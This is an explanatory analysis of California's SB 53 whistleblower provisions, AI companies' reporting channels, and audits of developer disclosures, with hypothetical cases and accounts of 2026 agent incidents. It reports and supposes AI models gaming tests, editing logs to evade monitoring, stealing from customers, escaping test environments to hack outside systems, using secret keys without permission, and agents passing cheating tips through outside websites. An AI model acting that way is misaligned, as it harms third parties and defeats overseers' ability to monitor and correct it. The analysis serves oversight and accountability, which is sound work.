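OpenAI has published the most about its process. It opened an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, according to the web page that introduces OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, and that October it became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is dated 12 January. Employees and contractors can use the line, and a safety concern can be about any risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, so they don't have to estimate whether more than 50 people might die. OpenAI promises that it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and it sends follow-up questions through the line.

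OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and may escalate it to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". The review is meant to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, so it could end without anyone establishing whether the danger is real.

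OpenAI commits to telling the person who raised a safety concern when the review is over, but not to the monthly updates SB 53 requires. If a covered employee reports a catastrophic danger and hears nothing until a three-month review ends, OpenAI will have broken the act. It's also unclear how OpenAI would treat a report that it had broken its own framework. The policy lists this as an example of a safety concern, but SB 53 makes it a violation of law, which the policy treats as misconduct.

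The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier version of the policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, but found no explicit commitment to monthly updates, to quarterly sharing with officers and directors, or to a separate route for reports about senior leaders. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but employees can't tell from the policy.

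A company can open a hotline to everyone without conceding that everyone has rights under section 1107.1. The fact that anyone can use OpenAI's line therefore doesn't show that OpenAI regards all its employees as covered, contrary to what AIWI suggests.

Anthropic has published less. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more soon. By late January 2026, Anthropic had released a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main document on catastrophic risk. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial hotline system. According to AIWI, Anthropic had separate, unpublished policies for other violations of law. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert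 system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

A channel for reporting breaches of one policy covers only what that policy requires. Anthropic issued a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Stelling and colleagues note that it no longer contains a commitment to pause development unilaterally. An employee who thinks Anthropic should pause therefore has no broken commitment to report. SB 53's process must also cover matters that may not breach the policy, such as a late incident report to the state.

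Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for companies to do so, records that all three acknowledge having one. It also finds that none of the six developers it checked publishes outcomes, such as how many reports it received. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish either their policies or their statistics, so they could be running good systems that outsiders can't assess. The Information, a technology news site, reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

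In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a collection of survey responses, at least four companies confirmed that they protect people who report in "good faith" or with "reasonable cause to believe". The question offered the two standards as alternatives, so the answers don't show whether these companies protect someone whose report is honest but poorly grounded.

### The "speak-up culture" scores

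In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and they later revised the assessment. One of their 65 criteria was "speak-up culture", meaning how firmly the framework commits the company to letting staff report problems.

Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. Anthropic had promised an anonymous channel to its Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a way to send reports about that officer to the board. It had also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 25%. The other companies included Google DeepMind and Meta, and nearly all of them scored 10% or lower.

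These scores are a poor guide to where it's safest to report, because they measure commitments in one document, not how companies treat people. OpenAI lost marks because its framework doesn't promise to refrain from retaliation, even though its separate whistleblowing policy does. xAI scored three times as high as OpenAI, though it hasn't published a whistleblowing policy.

However, the scores do capture a difference that matters in California, because SB 53 makes a promise in a company's framework binding, while a promise in a whistleblowing policy may not be enforceable. AIWI warns that American employment contracts usually preserve management's discretion. OpenAI's promise would therefore be stronger if the company copied it into its framework.

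### What staff know and believe

Most of the public evidence about employees' views comes from AIWI. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and reports that a large share didn't know about or understand their company's internal system. One person found even asking uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone attended training on whistleblowing.

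The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode with AIWI founder Karl Koch, reports similar results from a survey of staff at frontier developers. Most didn't know whether their company had a policy. About half weren't confident they could tell whether something they saw was a serious cause for concern. Those people are the most likely to believe something in good faith without being sure they have reasonable cause to believe it.

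This evidence is weak. AIWI's open call doesn't give the number of people interviewed or explain how AIWI chose them. People who talk to a whistleblowing charity may distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. They may also know more about whistleblowing than their colleagues, in which case awareness is even lower than the results suggest. AIWI collected at least some of the answers before SB 53 took effect, so the notices the act requires may have raised awareness since then.

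AIWI is running a better survey, designed with Coventry University and approved by the university's ethics board. It invited staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks them which concerns they could raise, what stops them, and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has promised a report. Respondents needn't name their employer, so AIWI checks that they are genuine partly by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer. Those who volunteer may still differ from other staff, and letting them hide their employer will make it hard to show which companies' channels work.

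Fear may also stop workers from raising concerns in ordinary discussion. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports on a study which found that AI workers keep quiet about safety in meetings because they worry about their reputations. If that is common, an anonymous channel is more necessary. It may also be safer, because someone who has never complained aloud is harder to identify among the six.

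### Reporting inside or outside

A company can act on a report faster than the state can. Its staff already understand the model, and it can rerun a test or delay a release within days. OpenAI reasonably calls safety concerns "high context", because a state official would need much more explanation than a colleague. The Institute for Law & AI also values the quarterly briefings, which let directors see what worries employees and how management has responded.

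The briefings could also affect what the company tells the public. SB 53 excuses a false statement if it was a reasonable mistake made in good faith. Once officers have read a report that a test is missing, the company will struggle to use that defense for a later claim that it ran every test.

The process doesn't oblige the company to announce anything. The company can investigate properly and fix the problem, which is good for safety, without telling outsiders. It can also decide that the risk is acceptable without the public learning that anyone disagreed. If lawyers run the investigation, the company may claim that attorney-client privilege keeps the discussions secret. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that rules this out.

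AIWI also describes six insiders who spoke up and eventually gave their names, and sixteen anonymous disclosures through journalists. It found that in most of the cases it studied, people raised the concern internally first and usually went outside after that failed. These cases show that internal channels sometimes fail, but not how often, because an employee whose company fixes the problem has little reason to call a journalist.

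Employees don't have to use the internal process before going to the authorities, which makes it less risky for them. The monthly updates can also help someone decide when to go to the attorney general. But the order still matters, because an internal report tells the company what the employee knows. If the attorney general's office later asks about the same missing test, the company will look again at the same six people. An employee who expects the company to do nothing has good reason to talk to a lawyer before using the channel, and perhaps to go to the attorney general first.

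## Which misalignment findings an employee may safely report

Whether an employee can safely report a finding to the attorney general depends heavily on what the finding is. Four hypothetical examples illustrate the limits. All involve the same frontier model, which a large frontier developer released in March and hasn't modified since. Everyone involved works in California.

- Flattering test results: In June, researchers disguise the company's safety tests as ordinary customer requests. The model gives dangerous help in 8% of them, against 1% in the original tests. It behaves better when it suspects a test, so the results published in March make it look safer than it is.
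- Hidden deception: While writing code inside the company, the model edits its activity logs so that the monitoring system misses actions the company has forbidden. Nobody comes to harm.
- Many small thefts: Over several months, the model moves $300 from the account of each of four million customers into accounts it has opened itself. The total is $1.2 billion.
- A skipped reassessment: The company's frontier AI framework promises a new assessment of catastrophic risk six months after release. September passes without one.

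| Finding | Must the company publish it? | Must it tell OES? | Does the law protect a covered employee who reports it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering test results | No | Probably not | Only if they point to a catastrophic danger or the company has broken the law |
| Hidden deception | No | Yes, within 15 days, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, if it points to a catastrophic danger or the company misses the deadline |
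| Many small thefts | No | Probably not | Only if the company has broken the law |
| Skipped reassessment | No | No | Yes |

Some of these answers could change if the company has promised more disclosure in its own framework. If the company assesses what a finding means for catastrophic risk from internal use, it must include that assessment in its confidential summaries to OES.

### Why the answers differ

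The flattering test results show that the company's evidence of safety is unreliable, but section 1107.1 protects reports of danger, so the researchers need to know what the model does in that 8% of cases. They probably have reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger if it gives expert instructions for making a nerve agent, but not if it only helps people cheat on their taxes. Someone who notices the pattern early may need to run more experiments before the law protects them, and the company can refuse to provide the computing time.

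An employee may be able to report a violation instead. If the company's framework promises a new assessment whenever a test proves unreliable, and the company doesn't carry one out, any employee can report that. Any employee can also report a materially false public statement about catastrophic risk.

The company may have to report the model's deception as a critical safety incident, depending on whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Hiding attempts to copy its own weights would probably meet this condition, but hiding a skipped software check probably wouldn't. The July 2025 draft described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) had no such condition, so either deception would have counted as a critical safety incident.

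The act also sets no baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A company could argue that an unmodified model is as risky as it was in March, and that only the company's knowledge has changed. Comparing the risk with the company's previous estimate makes more sense, because otherwise deception by an unmodified model could almost never qualify.

Some employees can report sooner than others. Suppose the edited logs meet the condition and the company discovers them on 1 June. A covered employee who sees a catastrophic danger can report it that day. Other employees have no violation to report until the company misses its deadline on 16 June. Even then, they may not know whether the company has reported the incident, because the public can't request these reports. For urgent incidents, the Institute for Law & AI sees a useful side effect in that companies have a reason to tell staff what they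 have already reported.

The small thefts add up to more than $1 billion, and theft without human oversight is one of the kinds of conduct the act lists. But no single incident came close to that amount, so the thefts probably don't meet the definition of catastrophic risk. An employee could still use section 1102.5 if the company broke another law, for example by illegally concealing the losses from its customers.

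The skipped reassessment reveals the least about the model but is the easiest to report. Breaking the framework violates SB 53, so an employee doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger. A vague promise can still lead to disputes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the act with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied the accusation. An employee who knew how the company had interpreted its own promise could help settle such a dispute.

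### How the reporter's job changes the answer

The next table shows whom the law protects for reporting each finding. It assumes the company has broken no law except by skipping the reassessment or, for the hidden deception, by missing the incident report deadline.

| Finding | Safety researcher | Product engineer | Contractor | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering test results | If they point to a catastrophic danger | No | No | No |
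| Hidden deception | If it points to a catastrophic danger, or the report is overdue | Only if the report is overdue | No | Only from their own employer, if the report is overdue |
| Many small thefts | No | No | No | No |
| Skipped reassessment | Yes | Yes | No | Only from their own employer |

Under section 1102.5, a company can't defeat a safety researcher's whistleblower claim by arguing that finding problems like these and telling a manager about them was ordinary work. According to Advocate Magazine's *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, California courts protect a disclosure even if it falls within the employee's general duties, and the employee's motive doesn't matter. Section 1107.1 doesn't state this rule, but it covers only people whose job includes managing these risks, so a court could hardly exclude reports made as part of that job.

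Suppose a product engineer comes across the nerve agent instructions while looking into a customer's complaint. SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer for reporting the danger to the attorney general, or even to a manager. The engineer would also be unprotected for telling a covered colleague, even though that colleague could then pass the warning on with protection. If a manager asks the engineer to fix the flaw, the engineer has a stronger claim to protection, because they are then arguably responsible for addressing the risk.

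A contractor has no protection under either section unless they are legally an employee. Contractors can report to Cal OES as members of the public, and its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page states that submissions are confidential. However, members of the public can report only critical safety incidents, and must explain why the event qualifies. The hidden deception might qualify, but the skipped reassessment wouldn't. If the company works out who sent the report, nothing in SB 53 stops it from ending the contract.

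An outside evaluator has some protection against retaliation by their own employer. Advocate Magazine notes that section 1102.5 covers reports of violations by third parties, so a testing firm in California can't fire an evaluator for telling the state that the developer skipped its reassessment. But the developer can stop hiring the firm. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch warn that the developer can also use non-disclosure agreements to stop evaluators from reporting a danger, even when mass harm is imminent. The July draft of SB 53 would have barred contracts that prevented testing firms or their staff from warning the attorney general or a federal authority.

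### Companies report incidents, employees can report risks

A covered employee can report a danger before it harms anyone, but the incidents a company must report are mostly ones that have already done harm. Ganz and Koch think this puts the heaviest responsibility on the wrong people. They argue that a company that discovers a new risk in a released model doesn't have to update its risk assessment, or do anything about the risk until someone is hurt.

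This claim goes slightly too far, because the company may have to report deception that harms no one and may have committed to reporting more in its framework. But the claim is right about the nerve agent instructions. If the company learned in June that its model was giving them to customers, SB 53 wouldn't by itself require it to warn OES, but a covered employee who knew could tell the attorney general the same day.

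Legal guidance can confuse risks with incidents. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), from a publisher of legal training materials, describes an engineer who notices that an AI system could overload a regional power grid and cause over $1 billion in damage. The engineer reports this internally, and the company investigates and "reports the critical safety incident". But the grid hasn't failed, so the company has no incident to report. It's also doubtful that SB 53 would protect the engineer, because a faulty output isn't a cyberattack, a crime or an evasion of control.

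The San Francisco Public Press's comparison of whistleblower laws wrongly lists reports made before harm occurs as "Not protected" under SB 53, although the article acknowledges an exception for predicted catastrophes. Senator Wiener told the newspaper in November 2025 that he thought protection applied "before or after" harm. The act's text supports him if the employee is covered and the danger is catastrophic. The act also protects employees who report violations that haven't harmed anyone.

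One argument for giving companies the narrower duty is that a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, so it needs to know exactly which events count. An employee who stays silent faces no penalty under the act. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September version, quotes a related objection from the Chamber of Progress, which feared that companies would be investigated over what a model might do rather than what it had demonstrably done.

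But the legislature did require companies to report some deception even if it has caused no harm, and it could have done the same for a model that gives customers expert help with weapons. Letting employees report these risks is a poor substitute for requiring companies to, because an employee may reasonably decide to stay quiet to protect their job.

### How large and how concentrated the harm must be

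The 50-person threshold depends on how bad an event would be, not on how many deaths to expect on average. A 90% chance of an accident that kills 40 people means more deaths on average than a 2% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 (36 against 20), but only the attack could be a catastrophic risk. Even the attack might not qualify, because the risk must be "material" and the danger "substantial", and the act doesn't attach a probability to either word.

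Property damage above the $1 billion threshold can make a risk catastrophic, but section 1107.1 protects reports of danger to "public health or safety", so an employee who reports a risk to property alone may not be protected. If a model could destroy $2 billion worth of business records without hurting anyone, the company could argue that the danger was only financial. A court might reject this argument because it would leave the property threshold with little purpose, but an employee can't be sure that it would.

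The harm must also come from a single incident. An employee could argue that one flaw in one model caused all four million of the small thefts, and that courts must interpret the act liberally. But the bill's history favors the company. The July draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which could have included a long series of thefts, and the legislature later removed everything after "incident". However, it also broadened the definition by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

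If the developer lost control of the model and this injured one customer, the company would have to tell OES, because that kind of incident has no minimum number of victims. But it probably wouldn't have to report $1.2 billion in small thefts. This matters for misalignment because a released model can repeat the same bad behavior across millions of conversations, doing a little harm in each.

### Deception during a test

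A model's deception doesn't count as a critical safety incident if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Here, "this behavior" most naturally means using deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, also describes the exception as covering tests designed to bring out deception.

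On this reading, the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If researchers give a model a staged opportunity to deceive them and it does, the company doesn't have to report it. But the company must report a model that unexpectedly falsifies its logs during a coding test, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

This also fits the exception's likely purpose. Without it, a company could create a reportable incident every time a test elicited deception, so it might run fewer of these tests. That worry is weaker when the deception is unexpected. Unexpected deception is also more informative, because nobody set out to elicit it.

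A company could reply that many tests have more than one purpose. A hacking test, for example, might also check whether the model respects its limits. Outsiders would find this hard to dispute because the company writes the test plan. An employee who had seen the original plan could say whether the company added the second purpose afterwards.

This question arose in 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Fortune reported that they were looking for information that would help them cheat. According to KQED, OpenAI had told them to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment. The exception therefore shouldn't cover any deception involved. Mission Local reported that an OES official told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. It may have failed one of the other conditions. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers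 it "far from clear" whether the incident reporting laws applied.

The flattering test results are a harder case. In March, the model may have behaved well to get through a test of dangerous chemistry. The test wasn't designed to detect deception, so the exception probably doesn't apply. But the company could argue that good behavior isn't a deceptive technique. It would also be hard to show that the model was trying to mislead anyone rather than just responding to the test's wording.

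The exception limits what counts as an incident but isn't part of the definition of catastrophic risk. A covered employee can therefore report a danger even if all the evidence comes from a deception test, though the company may have no duty to report the same result.

### Two sets of definitions

The whistleblower provisions in the Labor Code cover dangers from any foundation model, but the disclosure chapter covers only frontier models. For example, a frontier developer might also sell a smaller model that it trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If that model gives expert help with a nerve agent, a covered employee can report the danger. But the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the model, and SB 53 only encourages it to report a critical safety incident involving the model, even if people die. The employer must still be a frontier developer, so section 1107.1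 doesn't protect staff at a company that makes only smaller models.

The Labor Code also counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if the only harm is property damage. This doesn't add to what employees can report, but it helps more of them qualify as covered employees. A security engineer may find it much easier to show that a theft could cause financial losses than that it could kill someone.

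The meaning of "property" is less clear. The disclosure chapter includes intangible property, which could cover data and trade secrets, but the Labor Code chapter doesn't define the term. The Labor Code chapter does exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares, which would hardly be necessary if only physical property counted, so a court would probably include intangible property there too.

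The Labor Code's broader wording may be left over from earlier drafts. The whole bill still referred to foundation models in July 2025, before the legislature limited the disclosure duties to models above the computing threshold. The difference could matter more as training becomes more efficient. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers may eventually need less computing power to make a model capable of catastrophic harm. If such a model falls below the threshold, its developer won't have to report on it, but covered employees at a frontier developer will still be able to.

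## What audits of developers' own reports show

An employee's report adds new information only if the developer hasn't already published the same finding. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish many unfavorable findings about their models, including some about misbehavior that SB 53 would not have required them to disclose.

### What developers already publish

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, when it released the model. Before the release, OpenAI simulated how Astra would have continued 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times (0.135%). In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra extracted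 a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

The card also includes unfavorable results from outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be accessible. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These attacks included using fake identities to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so AISI couldn't tell how it would act in a real one.

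Another tester, Apollo Research, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 runs for Sol. Apollo warned against reading much into the low rate because it had only three days for testing and Astra's output identified the situation as a test in at least 41% of samples.

The figures for Sol are new evidence about a model that was already on the market. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI built a test that put forbidden but tempting targets next to extremely hard hacking problems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked those targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra, the newer model, in none. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish this about Sol, but a company has much more reason to publish a bad result for an old model when its new one does better.

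Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, draws on monitoring of the model's use inside the company. In less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. That rate could still mean thousands of cases in 100 million outputs. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

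Companies sometimes revise these documents after release. By 29 September, OpenAI had made six entries in the Astra card's change log. One added a warning that finding no failures in OpenAI's tests doesn't prove the model is reliable elsewhere. None reported misbehavior that customers had encountered since launch.

### Blank categories

The broadest audits check which subjects a company has left out altogether. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 40, a marked decline from the year before (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). xAI and Midjourney scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*). Neither company shared any information about its models' risks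 or what it did to reduce them.

The index depends partly on the companies' cooperation. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, that submitted reports on their own models. The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. All the models came out before SB 53 took effect, so the scores can't show whether the act has helped.

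An index like this is useful for finding categories where a developer has published nothing. Anyone with a checklist can see that xAI published nothing about risk, so no employee has to risk a job to point it out. Since January, it has also been illegal for a large frontier developer to release a new frontier model without summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments. The index is less useful for finding partial omissions, because a developer that publishes ten test results and leaves out an eleventh can get the same score as one that publishes all eleven.

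The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. They worked from public material and the companies' answers to a survey, with a cutoff of 3 June. The survey lets the institute ask about things that companies don't routinely publish, such as their whistleblower protections, but the companies choose what to answer. The table gives some of the grades for the five American companies.

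| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | D |

None of the nine companies got a lower grade for sharing information than for assessing risk. Some findings may therefore be missing because nobody ran the test, rather than because the company withheld the result. Whistleblower protection does little in those cases because employees have no result to report, though they can report that the company skipped a test it had promised.

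An audit by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, concentrates on the period after release, for which SB 53 requires the least. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the audit's reviewers examined more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 developers document their models' effects. Among other practices, they checked whether developers report incidents and policy violations. Reviewers can identify a developer that never reports incidents this way, but they can't count the incidents left out by a developer that reports only some.

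### Promises that companies never made

Auditors of safety frameworks look for missing commitments. Stelling and colleagues, whose "speak-up culture" scores also focused on written promises, gave the twelve frameworks overall scores from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Low scores were to be expected, because the standard came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it. But a company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could promise far more by copying commitments that others had already made.

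The companies' frameworks are weakest in areas that matter for misalignment. Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks, because they focus on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking. For loss of control of a model, they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

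These gaps also limit what employees can report. A company that writes in its framework that it "may consider" pausing development has hardly committed to pausing. If a researcher discovers a kind of deception that the framework doesn't cover, and managers ignore it, the researcher may have no violation of the framework to report.

Auditors can also compare versions of a framework. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. SB 53 should make such changes easier to spot, because companies must now publish a justification for any material change.

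Like the speak-up scores, the overall scores measure what companies have promised rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues also scored only whether each commitment was present, not how good it was.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

To catch a broken promise, an outsider has to compare the framework with what the company did. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, tried this in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's newly released coding model. Nolan (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

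OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before releasing the model.

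OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on tests and the judgment of its internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the model's system card. It also admitted having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relying on indirect tests.

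Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. That last point is hard to answer, because when a company explains its safety rule only at release, people may suspect that it fitted the rule to the model.

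When Nolan's article appeared on 10 February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project used public statements and documents to show what risk level OpenAI had assigned, what the framework said about that level, and that OpenAI had given no public sign of using the safeguards. It couldn't show when OpenAI had settled on its interpretation of the framework. The complaint looks weak if staff had worked with that interpretation for months, but much stronger if someone first proposed it shortly before the launch. OpenAI's internal records would probably show which happened, but only insiders can see them.

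### Findings that nobody wrote up

A close reading of a single document can find a more precise gap than an index can. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model thought it was being tested and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema notes that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much safer the model looks in the audit than it is.

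An outsider also can't tell whether Anthropic never measured the effect or measured it and left it out. cheema could raise the question only after Anthropic had published the 43%. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the same card and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it relies largely on evidence that Anthropic selected.

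All of these methods can show an auditor that a category is empty, but none can show that someone made a finding and never wrote it up. Redactions are less of a problem because, unlike unwritten findings, they show readers where to ask questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August with some passages removed, has a section on what it redacts.

Some incidents are hard to find even with full access to a developer's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July.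 It had missed the fourth, which dated from January, and found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found nothing else as serious.

No audit of published documents could have found the January incident, because Anthropic apparently didn't know about it for seven months. Whistleblower protection wouldn't have helped either unless an employee had happened to read the right transcript, since employees can report only problems they have noticed. The incident came to light through preparations to show the transcripts to an outsider.

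Outsiders can also find the behavior themselves. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI published this on 4 August, eleven weeks before Anthropic published its full analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October.

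AISI could do this because it had access to the model and was free to publish. Few outsiders have both. Victims of a model's actions may discover them without special access, but if a model misbehaves only inside the company, for example by editing its own activity logs, there may be no outside victim, and probably only employees will know.

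## What insiders added in the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly ignored limits the company had set. Some left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Separately, agents used a German wiki to exchange messages, including tips on cheating at their tasks. Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside researchers and anonymous insiders each made part of this public, so readers can compare what each knew.

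Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, was the first to report it, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when the company still didn't know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility five days later. The wiki episode stayed out of the news until 4 September, when Seetharaman and Satter reported it for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

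### Who disclosed each fact first

| Date in 2026 | What became public | First source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI system had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | An unreleased OpenAI model had left its test environment in a separate incident | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were behind the break-in | OpenAI |
| 28 July | Agents had also used a few accounts on other services, some of them during other tests | OpenAI |
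| 31 July | OpenAI had found several cases of agents escaping | Press reports |
| August | Agents had set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI, in a conference talk |
| 26 August | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June | OpenAI, in its technical report |
| 4 September | Agents had used a German wiki to exchange messages | Outside researchers |
| 4 September | OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, and efforts to widen the inquiry had met resistance | Anonymous sources, through Reuters |
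| 5 September | The agents on the wiki were OpenAI's | OpenAI's confirmation |
| 7 September | The European Commission had received a report on the wiki | European Commission |
| 9 September | Agents had left messages on more than ten other sites | Outside researchers, through Reuters |

More of these facts came first from OpenAI than from any other source, and under the state's reading of SB 53, it did not have to report the break-in. But its early statements were incomplete. On 28 July, OpenAI announced that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later, it disclosed that a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, its next release, had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Both statements can be true, since the second concerns a different target and a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Still, anyone who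 relied on the first statement would have missed this important fact about a model related to Astra until about a week before Astra came out.

The late July press reports are harder to assess. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal as victims. OpenAI later explained that agents had broken into an application belonging to one of Modal's customers, and Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. The entry's AI-written summary doesn't identify the reporters' sources. Even if those sources were insiders, OpenAI had acknowledged some of the wider activity three days earlier.

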